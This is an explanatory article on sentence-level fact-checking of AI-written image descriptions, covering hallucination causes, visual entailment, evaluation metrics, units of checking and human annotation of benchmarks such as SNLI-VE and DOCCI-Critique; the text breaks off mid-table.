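# Fact-Checking AI Image Descriptions Sentence by Sentence

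## What a sentence-level checker does

A sentence-level checker is a program that finds false statements in an AI-written description of an image. It takes the image and the text, splits the text into sentences, and labels each one as true of the image or not. Some checkers also write a short explanation of each error, which a second program can use to correct the sentence. Researchers use checkers to compare AI systems and to clean the image-text pairs they use to train new ones.

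The descriptions come from vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. A typical model combines an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, with a large language model, which writes by predicting one fragment of text after another. A connector converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process alongside words. Asked to describe a photograph in detail, such a model now writes a whole paragraph. *Unblocking Fine-Grained Evaluation of Detailed Captions* (Gordon, Bitton and colleagues, 2025) collected descriptions of 100 photographs from 14 models, and they averaged 7.3 sentences and about 750 characters. The same model can serve as a captioner, which writes descriptions, or as a checker, which judges them.

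### Why the descriptions contain errors

Researchers call a false statement about the image a hallucination. The term at first covered only objects. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues used it for cases such as a caption that puts a woman on a bench when the photograph has no bench. According to *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), later work widened it to wrong attributes (calling a blue car red), wrong relations between objects, and finally any inaccuracy. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations that conflict with the image from those that conflict with established facts about the world. The checkers described here deal with conflicts with the image.

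One cause is that language models learn which words tend to go together. Rohrbach and colleagues illustrated this with a caption that put a fork beside a plate of broccoli. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork". Across the captioners they tested, those that hallucinated more also tended to make errors like the language model's. The 2025 survey also lists noisy training data and poor matching between visual and verbal representations as causes.

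Those captions were one sentence long. In longer texts, errors become more common towards the end. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) reports the share of object mentions that were false in 1,500 descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, an older open model. The share was 4.12% in the first claim of a description, 6.81% in the second, 9.74% in the third and 17.92% from the fourth onwards.

The cause is less settled. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) points to a snowball effect, in which an early mistake makes the text that follows less reliable. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, attribute it to the model's tendency to give a coherent and complete answer. They cropped photographs to about a third of their area, and in a separate test they put two sentences describing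 the picture into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made false objects appear earlier. They argue that the model runs out of things it has recognised and adds others that would suit the scene. The cropping test is stronger evidence because it leaves less to describe without adding text or introducing an earlier mistake. The three models tested are now old, so the size of the effect in current captioners is uncertain.

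Newer captioners make fewer errors. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), people labeled about 104,000 sentences and found errors in 26.6% of those written by the older captioner ShareGPT and 6.5% of those written by GPT-5. Even at 6.5% per sentence, a ten-sentence description would contain at least one error about half the time if errors were independent (1 − 0.935¹⁰ ≈ 0.49).

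### What older measures miss

For years, researchers scored captions by comparing them with reference captions that people had written for the same image. CIDEr, a common measure of this type, counts the short word sequences that the two captions share and gives rare sequences more weight. It does not use the image. In the bench example, Rohrbach and colleagues report a CIDEr score of 0.87 for the false caption and 0.54 for a true caption that mentioned only a woman talking on a cell phone.

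Image-text similarity does without the references. CLIPScore, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, introduced, relies on CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million image-caption pairs from the web to place matching images and captions close together. CLIP turns the image into one vector **v** of 512 numbers and the caption into another, **c**. The score is

CLIPScore(**c**, **v**) = 2.5 × max(cos(**c**, **v**), 0),

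where the cosine measures how nearly the two vectors point in the same direction. This works quite well on short captions. Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs in which one caption was true and the other had a single noun phrase swapped for a plausible wrong one, "bicycle" for "motorcycle" for instance. CLIPScore ranked the true caption higher in 87.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

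That test, however, only requires choosing between two nearly identical captions of one photograph, while a checker has to judge a single sentence with no alternative to compare it with. When Gordon and colleagues used CLIPScore to separate true from false sentences in their long descriptions, it scored 0.48, where chance is 0.5. Saito and colleagues got similar results from two other image-text matching models, BLIP and TripletCLIP, which averaged 52.6 and 52.0, where chance is 50. One vector for a whole sentence seems too coarse to capture whether a number is on the front of a car or its side.

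Both kinds of measure also give a full description a single score, so a low score doesn't show where the error is. *PoSh*, a paper on scoring detailed descriptions, criticizes CIDEr and similar metrics for this. It argues that they were designed for short texts, and that long texts need scores that tie errors to specific passages. The sentence is a workable unit for this. Saito and colleagues chose it over the exact phrase partly because annotators' judgements about where an error begins and ends are more subjective.

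### From text inference to visual entailment

Checkers borrow their central idea from natural language inference, the task of deciding what follows from a text. The given text is the premise, and the sentence being tested is the hypothesis. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built a collection of about 570,000 such pairs in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed workers a photo's caption, without the photo, and asked for three new sentences. Their instructions used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The sentence "There are animals outdoors" follows from this premise, so its label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, but the premise doesn't establish whether it is, so the label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" can't be true of the same dogs at the same moment, so the label is contradiction.

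Xie, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Entailment*, replaced the caption with the photograph that it described. For an image *i* and a sentence *h*, their three labels are:

- entailment, if the image gives enough evidence to conclude that *h* is true (*i* ⊨ *h*);
- contradiction, if it gives enough evidence to conclude that *h* is false (*i* ⊨ ¬*h*);
- neutral, if it does neither.

Using a photograph instead of a caption as the premise also changes which claims can be checked. A photograph usually shows a good deal that its caption leaves out, so it may well show whether there is a stick in the field, though it won't show what the dogs are called.

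Researchers who check descriptions usually merge the labels "neutral" and "contradiction" into one, "non-entailment". *What You See is What You Read?* (Yarom, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) does this for its collection of image-text pairs, which annotators judged by answering "Does the image present all the details described in the text correctly?" Merging the labels makes a checker strict, because a sentence fails if even one of its details is contradicted or unsupported by the image.

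### One description, five steps

Gordon and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a five-sentence description of a street scene. In the first sentence, a person rides a motorcycle down a city street. In the second, the motorcycle is "parked on the side of the road" while its rider does a wheelie in the middle of the street. The other three add a passing cable car, parked cars and onlookers.

The program first splits the paragraph into its five sentences. The checker receives each sentence along with the earlier text, because "the motorcycle" in the second sentence means the one from the first.

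The checker should next set aside sentences that make no claim about the picture. None of the five qualifies. One says the cable car contributes to "the lively atmosphere of the scene," which is a matter of taste, but it also asserts that there is a cable car, so it still needs checking. Another description from the same collection has a better candidate. After counting a row of flamingos, it says what flamingos eat, which no photograph of them standing in water could confirm or refute. Human annotators could label sentences without a checkable claim "Nothing to assess." Gordon and colleagues' automatic pipeline does not yet include this step and runs the checker on every sentence.

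Their checker, a vision-language model called VNLI-Critique that they trained for this purpose, then answers yes or no to whether the sentence fits the image. It answers no for the motorcycle sentence, although half of the sentence is right, since the photograph does show a rider doing a wheelie in the street. The sentence also contradicts itself, because nobody does a wheelie on a parked motorcycle. A careful reader could notice the contradiction without the photograph, but would need the photograph to know which half to believe.

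When a sentence fails, the checker writes a critique identifying the faulty part, which a verdict alone could not do. Here the critique is that the motorcycle is in the middle of the street, not parked at the roadside.

In the last step, a separate language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in these experiments) receives the sentence and the critique, with instructions to fix the error and keep whatever else is relevant. The new sentence puts the motorcycle in the middle of the street and still mentions the wheelie. The rewrite depends on the critique, so a mistaken critique can turn a true statement into a false one. Ranking captioners doesn't require all five steps, because the verdicts are enough.

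### How researchers score a checker

Researchers test a checker by comparing its verdicts with human labels. The table shows ten sentences by three captioners, A, B and C, with invented numbers. The checker scores each sentence between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct, and flags those below 0.5.

| Sentence | Captioner | Human label | Checker's score | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
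| 1 | A | correct | 0.95 | correct |
| 2 | A | correct | 0.90 | correct |
| 3 | A | correct | 0.85 | correct |
| 4 | A | correct | 0.40 | incorrect |
| 5 | B | correct | 0.80 | correct |
| 6 | B | correct | 0.45 | incorrect |
| 7 | B | incorrect | 0.60 | correct |
| 8 | C | correct | 0.75 | correct |
| 9 | C | incorrect | 0.30 | incorrect |
| 10 | C | incorrect | 0.10 | incorrect |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong. The checker flagged four sentences (4, 6, 9 and 10). Sentences 9 and 10 are wrong, but 4 and 6 are false alarms, so precision is 2/4 = 0.50. Recall is the share of wrong sentences that the checker flagged. It flagged two of the three and missed sentence 7, so recall is 2/3, or about 0.67.

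The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. It is 0.57 for the class "incorrect" and 0.77 for the class "correct". Macro-F1 is the plain average of these, 0.67, so the two classes count equally however many sentences each contains. This equal weighting keeps a useless checker from scoring well. A checker that called every sentence correct would find no errors, yet it would be right 70% of the time on the ten sentences in the table and more than 90% of the time on GPT-5's descriptions. Its macro-F1 on the table would be 0.41.

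AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random correct sentence scores higher than a random incorrect one, so it does not depend on the 0.5 cut-off. The table has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, and the correct sentence scores higher in 19 of them, so AUROC is 0.90. Chance is 0.5, or 50 in papers that multiply AUROC by 100. Macro-F1 is lower, at 0.67, because of the cut-off. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.35 removes both false alarms and raises macro-F1 to 0.87 without changing AUROC. A high AUROC therefore means that a good cut-off may exist, but it does not identify that cut-off.

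Rank correlation measures how closely a checker's ranking of captioners matches the ranking from human labels. By the human labels, A has 100% of its sentences correct, B 67% and C 33%. By the checker's verdicts, the figures are 75%, 67% and 33%. The order is the same, so Spearman's ρ is 1, the highest possible value. The formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of captioners and *d* is the difference between a captioner's two ranks. Kendall's τ, a related measure, is also 1 here. It takes the number of pairs of captioners that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs. A checker that ranks captioners perfectly can still be unreliable on individual sentences. This one got three out of ten wrong, but two of those mistakes concern captioner B, one in each direction, and cancel out.

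### Truth without completeness

All of these scores measure only whether what a description says is true, so omissions don't lower them. Under Yarom and colleagues' definition, every detail in the text must be in the image, but the image may show more. A captioner that wrote "This is an outdoor scene" under every outdoor photograph would get a perfect score.

Among the 14 captioners in Gordon and colleagues' study, mPLUG-Owl3 wrote an average of two sentences per photograph, totaling 118 characters. Human annotators found about 80% of its sentences correct, a middling result. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote nearly twelve sentences per photograph and got 96% of them right. But mPLUG-Owl3 had the second-highest share of descriptions with no errors, at 71%, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash at 68%. Each additional sentence is another chance to make an error, so counting only error-free descriptions favors captioners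 that write less.

How much this matters depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of visually impaired people's reactions to automatic captions, in which some preferred wide coverage and others correctness. A short, safe description serves the first group poorly, and a sentence-level checker will not detect the fault. Some researchers therefore measure coverage as well. *Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces DCScore, a metric that assesses a description for hallucinations and for how comprehensively it covers the image.

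## Splitting a description and finding the sentences that make claims

Ordinary text-processing software can split a paragraph into sentences fairly easily. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) used the Natural Language Toolkit, a free Python library, to split the descriptions in its dataset, M-HalDetect. Such software mainly has to distinguish periods that end sentences from those in abbreviations. It is harder to decide what a verdict on a sentence should mean when the sentence makes several claims.

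In M-HalDetect, annotators marked segments of each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. Gunjal and colleagues counted a whole sentence as inaccurate if any segment was inaccurate or if the annotator was unsure about any part of it.

Gordon and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car in front of a mural. According to the description, the mural shows a Formula 1 car, "also red, with the number 16 prominently displayed on the side." The mural does show a red Formula 1 car with that number, but two annotators pointed out that the number is on the front. Under the strict rule, this one detail is enough to fail the sentence.

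### Longer sentences fail more often

Suppose each claim in a description is true with probability 0.95, and errors are independent. A sentence with *n* claims is then correct with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 95% for one claim, 90% for two and 81% for four. A captioner that spreads twelve claims over twelve short sentences gets about 95% of its sentences right. If it packs the same claims into three long sentences, it gets about 81% right, although it has made no more mistakes. The chance that the whole description is free of errors is 54% in both cases (0.95¹²), so that score doesn't depend on how the claims are divided into sentences.

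Real captioners differ in sentence length. In DOCCI-Critique, the benchmark that Gordon and colleagues built, InstructBLIP's sentences averaged 195 characters and PaLI-5B's averaged 70. On average, 61% of the sentences in an InstructBLIP description were correct, compared with 68% for PaLI-5B. But if the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of characters, an InstructBLIP sentence makes 2.8 times as many claims as a PaLI-5B sentence. At PaLI-5B's error rate per claim, only about 34% of sentences that long would be correct (0.68²·⁸), so InstructBLIP would be more accurate per claim.

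The published averages may exaggerate the difference, though. Dividing each captioner's characters per description by its sentences per description gives about 127 characters per sentence for InstructBLIP and 101 for PaLI-5B. Of all sentences pooled, 57% of InstructBLIP's and 67% of PaLI-5B's were correct. On these figures, sentence length would explain most of the gap but would not reverse it. Both calculations are rough, since a long sentence may contain padding instead of extra claims. Still, a difference of a few points between captioners with very different styles is weak evidence of which one makes more mistakes.

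### Smaller units than the sentence

One way around this is to check smaller units. The table shows what a checker would judge, and what it should find, when the racing-car sentence is split into units of different sizes.

| Unit | What the checker judges | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The full sentence | Incorrect |
| Segment | "on the side," separately from the rest | One segment incorrect |
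| Atomic proposition | The mural shows a Formula 1 car. The car in the mural is red. The car in the mural has the number 16 on it. The number is on the side of the car in the mural. | Three correct, one incorrect |
| Object | Mural, car, number | All present, no error found |

Labeling segments shows where in a sentence the error is. In M-HalDetect, sentences with errors tended to be either wrong throughout or wrong in only a few words, and a sentence label treats these alike. But segments are hard to find. A checker that Gunjal and colleagues trained on segments classified 83.9% of them correctly, while the version trained on sentences classified 79.2% of sentences correctly. However, they gave the segment version boundaries that people had drawn, and they describe its result as an upper bound. They couldn't use it on new text without a program to draw the boundaries. People also sometimes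 disagree about where the boundaries belong. When one attribute in a phrase was wrong, some annotators marked the attribute and others marked the whole phrase.

Atomic propositions avoid the boundary problem, because a language model writes them as new sentences, each with a single claim. They also make captioners with different styles easier to compare. The main drawback is the number of checks. *A Glance Is All You Need* (Jain, Barkur and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for CapMAS, an existing system that writes five captions of an image, merges them, extracts propositions, checks each one and rewrites the text. Its final descriptions averaged 186 words and 29.3 propositions. Sentences in HalDec-Bench, the benchmark by Saito and colleagues, average 17.8 words, so a 186-word description would have ten or eleven sentences of that length. Checking its propositions would take almost three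 times as many judgements as checking its sentences.

The whole CapMAS process took 115 seconds per image, while writing a single ordinary description took about 9 seconds on the same type of processor. Only part of the difference comes from extracting and checking propositions, because CapMAS also writes and merges several captions.

The choice of unit also changes the score. Of the 29.3 propositions, 22.3 were judged true, or about 76%. If the false ones were scattered at random, only about 47% of sentences with 2.8 propositions each would be entirely true. The same text could therefore be reported as about 76% accurate by proposition or 47% accurate by sentence. The true figure for CapMAS is uncertain, because the main comparison in the paper by Jain and colleagues gives it a precision of 85% on the same 400 images.

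Some researchers save time by checking only some of the propositions. In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward a captioner during training for statements that a judge model rates as true, and they allow at most five statements per description. They argue, plausibly, that judge models are very good at assessing short statements like these. But in a description with 29 statements, a limit of five would leave about five-sixths of them unchecked.

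The model that extracts the propositions may also introduce errors by leaving out a claim, adding one, or attaching a detail to the wrong object. *IntroConformal* (2026), a paper on making the answers of vision-language models more reliable, tries to prevent this with an extraction prompt that requires one fact per claim, no added inferences and no missing facts. Even an accurate extraction removes the connections between claims. If the sentence about the parked motorcycle becomes two propositions, "the motorcycle is parked" and "the rider is doing a wheelie," a checker given only one of them can't detect the contradiction and has to rely on the image alone.

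An even simpler approach is to extract only a list of objects. *Visual Fact Checker* (Ge, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to list the objects in a draft caption and an object detector to look for each one in the photograph. The language model then removed any that the detector didn't find. For photographs, the method only checks whether objects exist, so it would find the mural and the racing car but wouldn't correct a description that put the number on the wrong part of the car.

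The sentence is a reasonable compromise for many purposes. It is easy to find, it needs no rewriting, and a corrected sentence can go straight back into the paragraph. Propositions seem fairer for comparing captioners that write sentences of very different lengths, if the extraction is good.

### Sentences out of context

Splitting also separates a sentence from the text that explains it. Three sentences describe the mural. The first introduces it and the other two refer to "the mural," so a checker that received one of those two alone would have to guess what the phrase meant. The photograph also contains a real car, so the checker could easily look for the number 16 on the wrong car. The phrase "also red" depends on earlier text too.

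Pronouns cause the same problem. One sentence in another DOCCI-Critique description, of a row of flamingos, begins "They are standing in a body of water." Without the rest of the description, "they" could refer to people, posts or herons.

A checker can deal with this by reading the earlier text, as the one by Gordon and colleagues does. The M-HalDetect model reads the description from left to right in a single pass, so it can use all the preceding text to judge each sentence. The alternative is to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, as *IntroConformal* does by banning pronouns such as "it" and "they" from the extracted claims.

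However, rewriting can spread errors. The flamingo description gives the number of birds as eight, but there are eleven. If a program replaces "they" with "the eight flamingos," a true statement about where the birds are standing becomes false. Leaving the sentence unchanged and supplying the context avoids this, although the checker's input then includes the wrong count.

Even with context, one mistake can count as several. If there were no mural, all three sentences about it would be false. A captioner that mentions a nonexistent object in one sentence will score better than one that goes on to describe it, even though both made the same initial mistake.

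### Sentences that make no claim about the picture

Some sentences contain nothing to check against the image. Gordon and colleagues gave annotators the label "Nothing to assess" for these, and separately asked them whether each sentence included a claim about the image.

The flamingo description shows the difference. One sentence gives the number of flamingos as eight, which anyone can check by counting. Three annotators wrote that there were eleven, and another saw at least ten. The next sentence describes the birds standing in water, their reflections, and trees in the background. This can also be checked by looking at the photograph, and two annotators objected that they could see only distant foliage or a low shoreline. The photograph can't be used to check the later claim about diet: "Flamingos primarily eat brine shrimp, blue-green algae, small insects, mollusks, and crustaceans."

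A checker that can only answer "correct" or "incorrect" has no good answer for this sentence. The image doesn't show what flamingos eat, so the sentence is an error under the strict definition, even though it is a reasonable statement about flamingos. If the checker accepts it, a captioner can improve its score by adding encyclopedia facts.

The treatment of sentences that make no claims about the image can have a large effect on scores. In an invented example, a description has ten sentences. Six make claims about the image, one of which is false, and the other four are opinions or general knowledge. Leaving those four out gives a score of 5/6, or 83%. Counting them as correct gives 90%, and counting them as errors gives 50%.

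Opinions often share a sentence with a factual claim, so it is risky to set whole sentences aside. One description in M-HalDetect begins a sentence with "There are several trees visible in the background" and then adds that they are "providing a serene setting for the skateboarder's leisurely ride." The claim about the trees still needs checking. *FaithScore* (2023), an early method for scoring descriptions, handles this by splitting text at every punctuation mark. ChatGPT then keeps the "descriptive" pieces, drops the "analytical" ones, and breaks what is left into atomic facts about objects, attributes and relations. This would separate the trees from the opinion about the setting, because a comma comes between them. It would also cut the list of what flamingos eat into five fragments, most of which mean nothing alone.

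### What M-HalDetect gained from a third class

Gunjal and colleagues trained checkers with and without a separate class for opinions, so their results give some idea of how useful such a class is. They took 4,000 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and had InstructBLIP write four descriptions of each. They used 12,800 of the 16,000 descriptions for training and 3,200 for testing. Annotators marked each segment as "Accurate," "Inaccurate" or "Analysis," with "Unsure" as a last resort.

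"Analysis" covers interpretation and more complex reasoning about the scene. Annotators had to mark implausible analysis as inaccurate. For example, a remark about what a person is feeling is an error if there is no such person in the image. "Accurate" and "analysis" are hard to tell apart in practice, and many of the disagreements between annotators were about which of the two labels a segment should get.

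The checker they trained is a reward model, a model that scores texts so that developers can select or train for the better ones. They started with InstructBLIP itself and replaced its final layer, which normally helps choose the next word, with a classification head, a small layer that outputs a probability for each class. The model processes the image and the whole description once, and the head classifies each sentence at its last token (word or word fragment). In the segment version, it does this at the end of each segment.

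In the two-class version, analysis counts as accurate. In the three-class version it is separate. The results on the test descriptions were as follows.

| Unit | Classes | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Accurate, inaccurate | 79.2 | 78.4 |
| Sentence | Accurate, inaccurate, analysis | 71.4 | 70.8 |
| Segment | Accurate, inaccurate | 83.9 | 83.2 |
| Segment | Accurate, inaccurate, analysis | 77.2 | 76.9 |

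The three-class version scores lower because its task is harder. When Gunjal and colleagues merged its "accurate" and "analysis" answers after the fact, it did about as well as the two-class version, so adding the third class barely affected how well it found errors. The improvement after merging also implies that the sentence model confused accurate statements with analysis in roughly 8 of every 100 sentences, which makes it a usable but imprecise filter.

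More data might not have helped much. In a separate experiment, training on all of the descriptions instead of a quarter of them raised the F1 score from 71.4% to 74.1%.

The two-class version has a more serious weakness when it scores whole descriptions. Its training labels count segments marked "Analysis" as accurate, so it learns to give plausible subjective analysis very high scores. Gunjal and colleagues score a description by averaging, over its sentences, the logarithm of the probability that the sentence contains no hallucination. Suppose a description has four factual sentences, each with a probability of 0.80. Adding four harmless opinions, each with a probability of 0.99, raises the geometric mean probability per sentence from 0.80 to 0.89. The score therefore favors the description with more commentary, even though its factual claims are no more likely to be true.

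A third class reduces this problem because the model learns to distinguish observations from comments. Gunjal and colleagues chose the three-class version for their later experiments on selecting better descriptions. In the human evaluation, they similarly left out all analysis before measuring the share of inaccurate words. That seems right for any measure of accuracy, since otherwise a captioner could lower its error rate by adding remarks about the atmosphere, without correcting any errors.

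It is unclear how far the numbers apply to current captioners, because all the training descriptions came from InstructBLIP, which was weak by today's standards.

### Different rules for the same sentence

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 prompt a general-purpose model to do the filtering, though their instructions differ considerably. *IntroConformal* omits interpretive claims that the image alone cannot verify, such as "the scene is dynamic." *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to ignore statements about history, thoughts and future events, but to fail a caption if any visual detail is wrong or hard to confirm. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) deals with models that reason step by step about an image, and its annotation rules apply the visual check only to sentences that report a perception. The rules also allow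 small errors that don't matter to the question. This makes sense for reasoning, but less so for descriptions, because a reader may want any of the details.

Other researchers take the opposite approach. *Reasoning Matters* (2026), which concerns answers to questions about images, requires the judge to treat anything it can't confirm from the image as unsupported, including guesses about a person's intentions or identity. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations written by people, is slightly more lenient. Its guidelines generally count added facts as hallucinations if they can't be verified from the image, but allow plausible inferences. For example, saying that a generic tropical beach is in Thailand is a hallucination, but saying that a street is in Paris is fine if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.

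The *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization* prompt would ignore the sentence about what flamingos eat, while the *Reasoning Matters* prompt would count it against the model. The outcome under *IntroConformal* is hard to predict, because its prompt removes unverifiable claims only if they are interpretive or evaluative, and this sentence is neither. Hallucination rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both studies treated such sentences the same way.

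Hedged statements also need a rule, because a claim like "possibly a classic Porsche" is almost impossible to refute. *IntroConformal* removes the hedge, so the claim becomes "the car is a classic Porsche," and *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* likewise asks annotators to judge the underlying claim. This prevents captioners from avoiding errors by adding "possibly" everywhere. But it also penalizes a hedged wrong guess as heavily as a confident one, so captioners gain nothing by hedging when they are uncertain.

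Without a rule, the decision is left to the judge, which may be inconsistent. Jain and colleagues use an extraction prompt that requires every part of a caption to become a proposition. For a photograph of mountains, CapMAS's description included the claim that the place was "likely a popular hiking or nature-watching spot," and it scored 85% for precision. A description by the captioner that Jain and colleagues trained called the same landscape "serene and majestic" and scored 100%. The hiking claim may not explain the whole difference, but the judge evidently accepted "majestic." Jain and colleagues acknowledge in another example that their judge can accept subjective claims.

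### Checking some sentences against the world

Setting the flamingo sentence aside can leave an error in the text. If the sentence had said that flamingos eat mainly rabbits, checking it against the photograph would not reveal the error, but a reader would still want it caught.

Gordon and colleagues propose checking sentences in two stages. A classifier would first decide whether checking a sentence requires the image, as it does for "The cat is on the mat" but not for "A cat is a mammal." Sentences that need the image would go to VNLI-Critique, and the others to a separate program that checks general knowledge. Their annotators have already recorded whether each sentence's truth depended on the image, which provides the labels such a classifier would need. Gordon and colleagues didn't use these labels to train their checker. They suggest that the two-stage version could be more accurate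 and more efficient, but they have not tested it.

*SAIL-RL* (2025), a method for training models to decide when and how to reason, does something close to this with a single judge. Its prompt has the judge check visual claims against the image, and use established facts to check claims that neither the image nor the question can verify. The prompt makes an exception for imaginary scenes, so a green sky is acceptable if the image or the question has one. A text passes if every claim has support and fails if any claim contradicts a source, but the instructions don't cover statements that may be neither supported nor contradicted, such as "the man is thinking about lunch."

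A two-stage check would also need to handle sentences that mix claims about the image with claims about the world. Checking "The flamingos, which eat mainly brine shrimp, are standing in water" requires the photograph for where the birds are standing and a reference book for what they eat. A classifier that sent the whole sentence to only one checker would leave the other claim unchecked, so the system would have to split the sentence into separate claims first or send it to both checkers.

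## How people label sentences, and how far they agree

Errors in human labels limit what any test of a checker can show. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a checker that judges every sentence correctly will score 95%, and one that scores 97% must be repeating some of the annotators' mistakes. In the first large dataset for visual entailment, one of the three classes had an error rate much higher than 5%.

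### Labels made for captions

Xie and colleagues made that dataset, SNLI-VE, by replacing the captions in Bowman and colleagues' text pairs with the photographs they described and keeping the original labels. This produced about 565,000 labeled pairs. The photographs come from Flickr30k, a collection of 31,783 everyday scenes, each with five short captions by crowd workers.

The people who chose the labels never saw the photographs. This rarely matters for entailment and contradiction, because if a caption is true of a photograph, any sentence that follows from the caption is also true of the photograph, and any sentence that contradicts the caption is false. Neutral labels are less reliable, because the photograph may show whether a sentence is true even when the caption doesn't.

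*e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the caption "A man and woman getting married" and the hypothesis "A man and woman inside a church." The caption doesn't mention where the wedding is, so the label is neutral. Another caption of the same photograph describes an "open air wedding," so the correct label for the photograph is contradiction.

Such errors are common. *e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier check of 171 neutral pairs that found about 31% of the labels wrong, and reports a new check of another 150 that found 30.6% wrong. The error rate for the other two labels was about 1%. In a later hand-checked sample of 535 pairs, Kayser and colleagues found that 38.6% of the neutral labels were wrong. Samples of about 150 have a margin of error of roughly plus or minus seven points, so the true rate is probably between 30% and 40%.

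Do and colleagues then paid crowd workers to relabel the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets, with three workers per pair. One in ten pairs was a hidden test with a known answer, and workers couldn't submit the batch if they got it wrong. About 62% of the pairs stayed neutral, 21% became contradictions and 17% became entailments. Kayser and colleagues put the total share of changed labels at 39%.

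Do and colleagues checked 150 of the relabeled pairs and disagreed with 12% of the labels, down from 31% before the relabeling. They blamed 12 of the 18 disagreements on ambiguous examples and the other 6 on the workers. They had already discarded the pairs on which the three workers chose three different labels, about 5% of the total.

Neither team relabeled the much larger training set. Kayser and colleagues filtered it automatically by running a text inference model on the hypothesis with each of the photograph's five captions and removing a neutral pair if the captions together pointed strongly to another label. This reduced the error among neutral labels from 39% to 24% on their hand-checked sample, but only to 30% when they compared it with the relabeled validation set. Roughly a quarter or more of the neutral examples used to train a model on the filtered data are therefore still wrong.

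Researchers still use the corrected dataset. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef tested Llama 3.2 Vision on it without any training examples. The model's F1 score was 0.66 for entailment but only 0.23 for neutral, which they attribute partly to the ambiguity of the neutral class.

The corrected sets also added written explanations. Most came from an earlier project in which people explained labels for the text pairs, and they often don't suit a photograph. For a picture of a man cooking at home, one explanation reads "Cooking in his apartment is cooking." In a sample of the old explanations, Do and colleagues found only 57% relevant to the image. For the relabeled pairs, workers had to highlight the words in the hypothesis that decided the label and use at least half of them in a new explanation. The new explanations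 scored 83.5% for relevance.

### Five votes on a highlighted sentence

SNLI-VE's hypotheses are short sentences that people wrote to fit a label. To find out how often captioners make mistakes, people have to judge the captioners' own sentences. *PaliGemma 2* (Steiner, Pinto and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a family of open vision-language models, introduced the protocol that DOCCI-Critique later used.

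Annotators see the photograph and the whole description, with one sentence highlighted. They answer the question "What is the relationship of the highlighted sentence with respect to the image?" by choosing "Entailment," "Neutral," "Contradiction" or "Nothing to assess." Five people judge each sentence, and the majority decides. Neutral and contradiction both count as non-entailment.

Steiner and colleagues report an "overall binary agreement" of 0.84, which they describe as the proportion of cases in which all raters agree on the entailment category. This description is hard to interpret. It can't mean that all five annotators chose entailment for 84% of the sentences, at least not for the captioners in their main comparison. Even the best of those had 20.3% of its sentences labeled as non-entailment, so at most 79.7% could have had five votes for entailment.

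The 84% agreement figure could mean that all five annotators gave the same answer, entailment or not, on 84% of the sentences, or that two annotators picked at random agree 84% of the time. The first would imply much more reliable annotators. If annotators make mistakes independently and at the same rate, each is wrong about 3.4% of the time on the first reading (0.966⁵ ≈ 0.84) and about 8.7% of the time on the second (0.913² + 0.087² ≈ 0.84). On the second reading, all five would agree on only about 63% of sentences.

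Some of the agreement would also happen by chance. Across the nine captioners in the comparison, an average of 36% of sentences were non-entailed, so two people guessing at those rates would agree 54% of the time (0.64² + 0.36²). On the second reading, the annotators therefore achieved about 65% of the possible improvement over chance, (0.84 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), which is decent agreement but sounds less impressive than 0.84.

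However it is interpreted, the agreement figure measures only whether annotators made the same choice between entailment and everything else. Two annotators who reject a sentence for different reasons count as agreeing, as do five who all miss the same small detail.

### What is in DOCCI-Critique

Gordon and colleagues took their 100 photographs from DOCCI, a collection of varied real-life scenes with long human-written descriptions. The 14 captioners produced 1,400 descriptions, containing 10,216 sentences. Five annotators, recruited through the online platform Prolific and paid $20 an hour, judged each sentence with the four-option protocol, giving about 51,000 votes in total. Annotators who chose neutral or contradiction also had to write what was wrong, so a sentence can have up to five of these rationales.

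The table lists the captioners from least to most accurate. The second column of figures is the average share of correct sentences per description. The last column is a rough estimate of how many of the captioner's sentences the annotators rejected, calculated from its average number of sentences and its overall share of correct sentences.

| Captioner | Sentences per description | Correct sentences (%) | Rejected sentences (estimate) |
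|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 5.6 | 45.6 | 290 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 4.4 | 52.7 | 210 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.2 | 60.0 | 170 |
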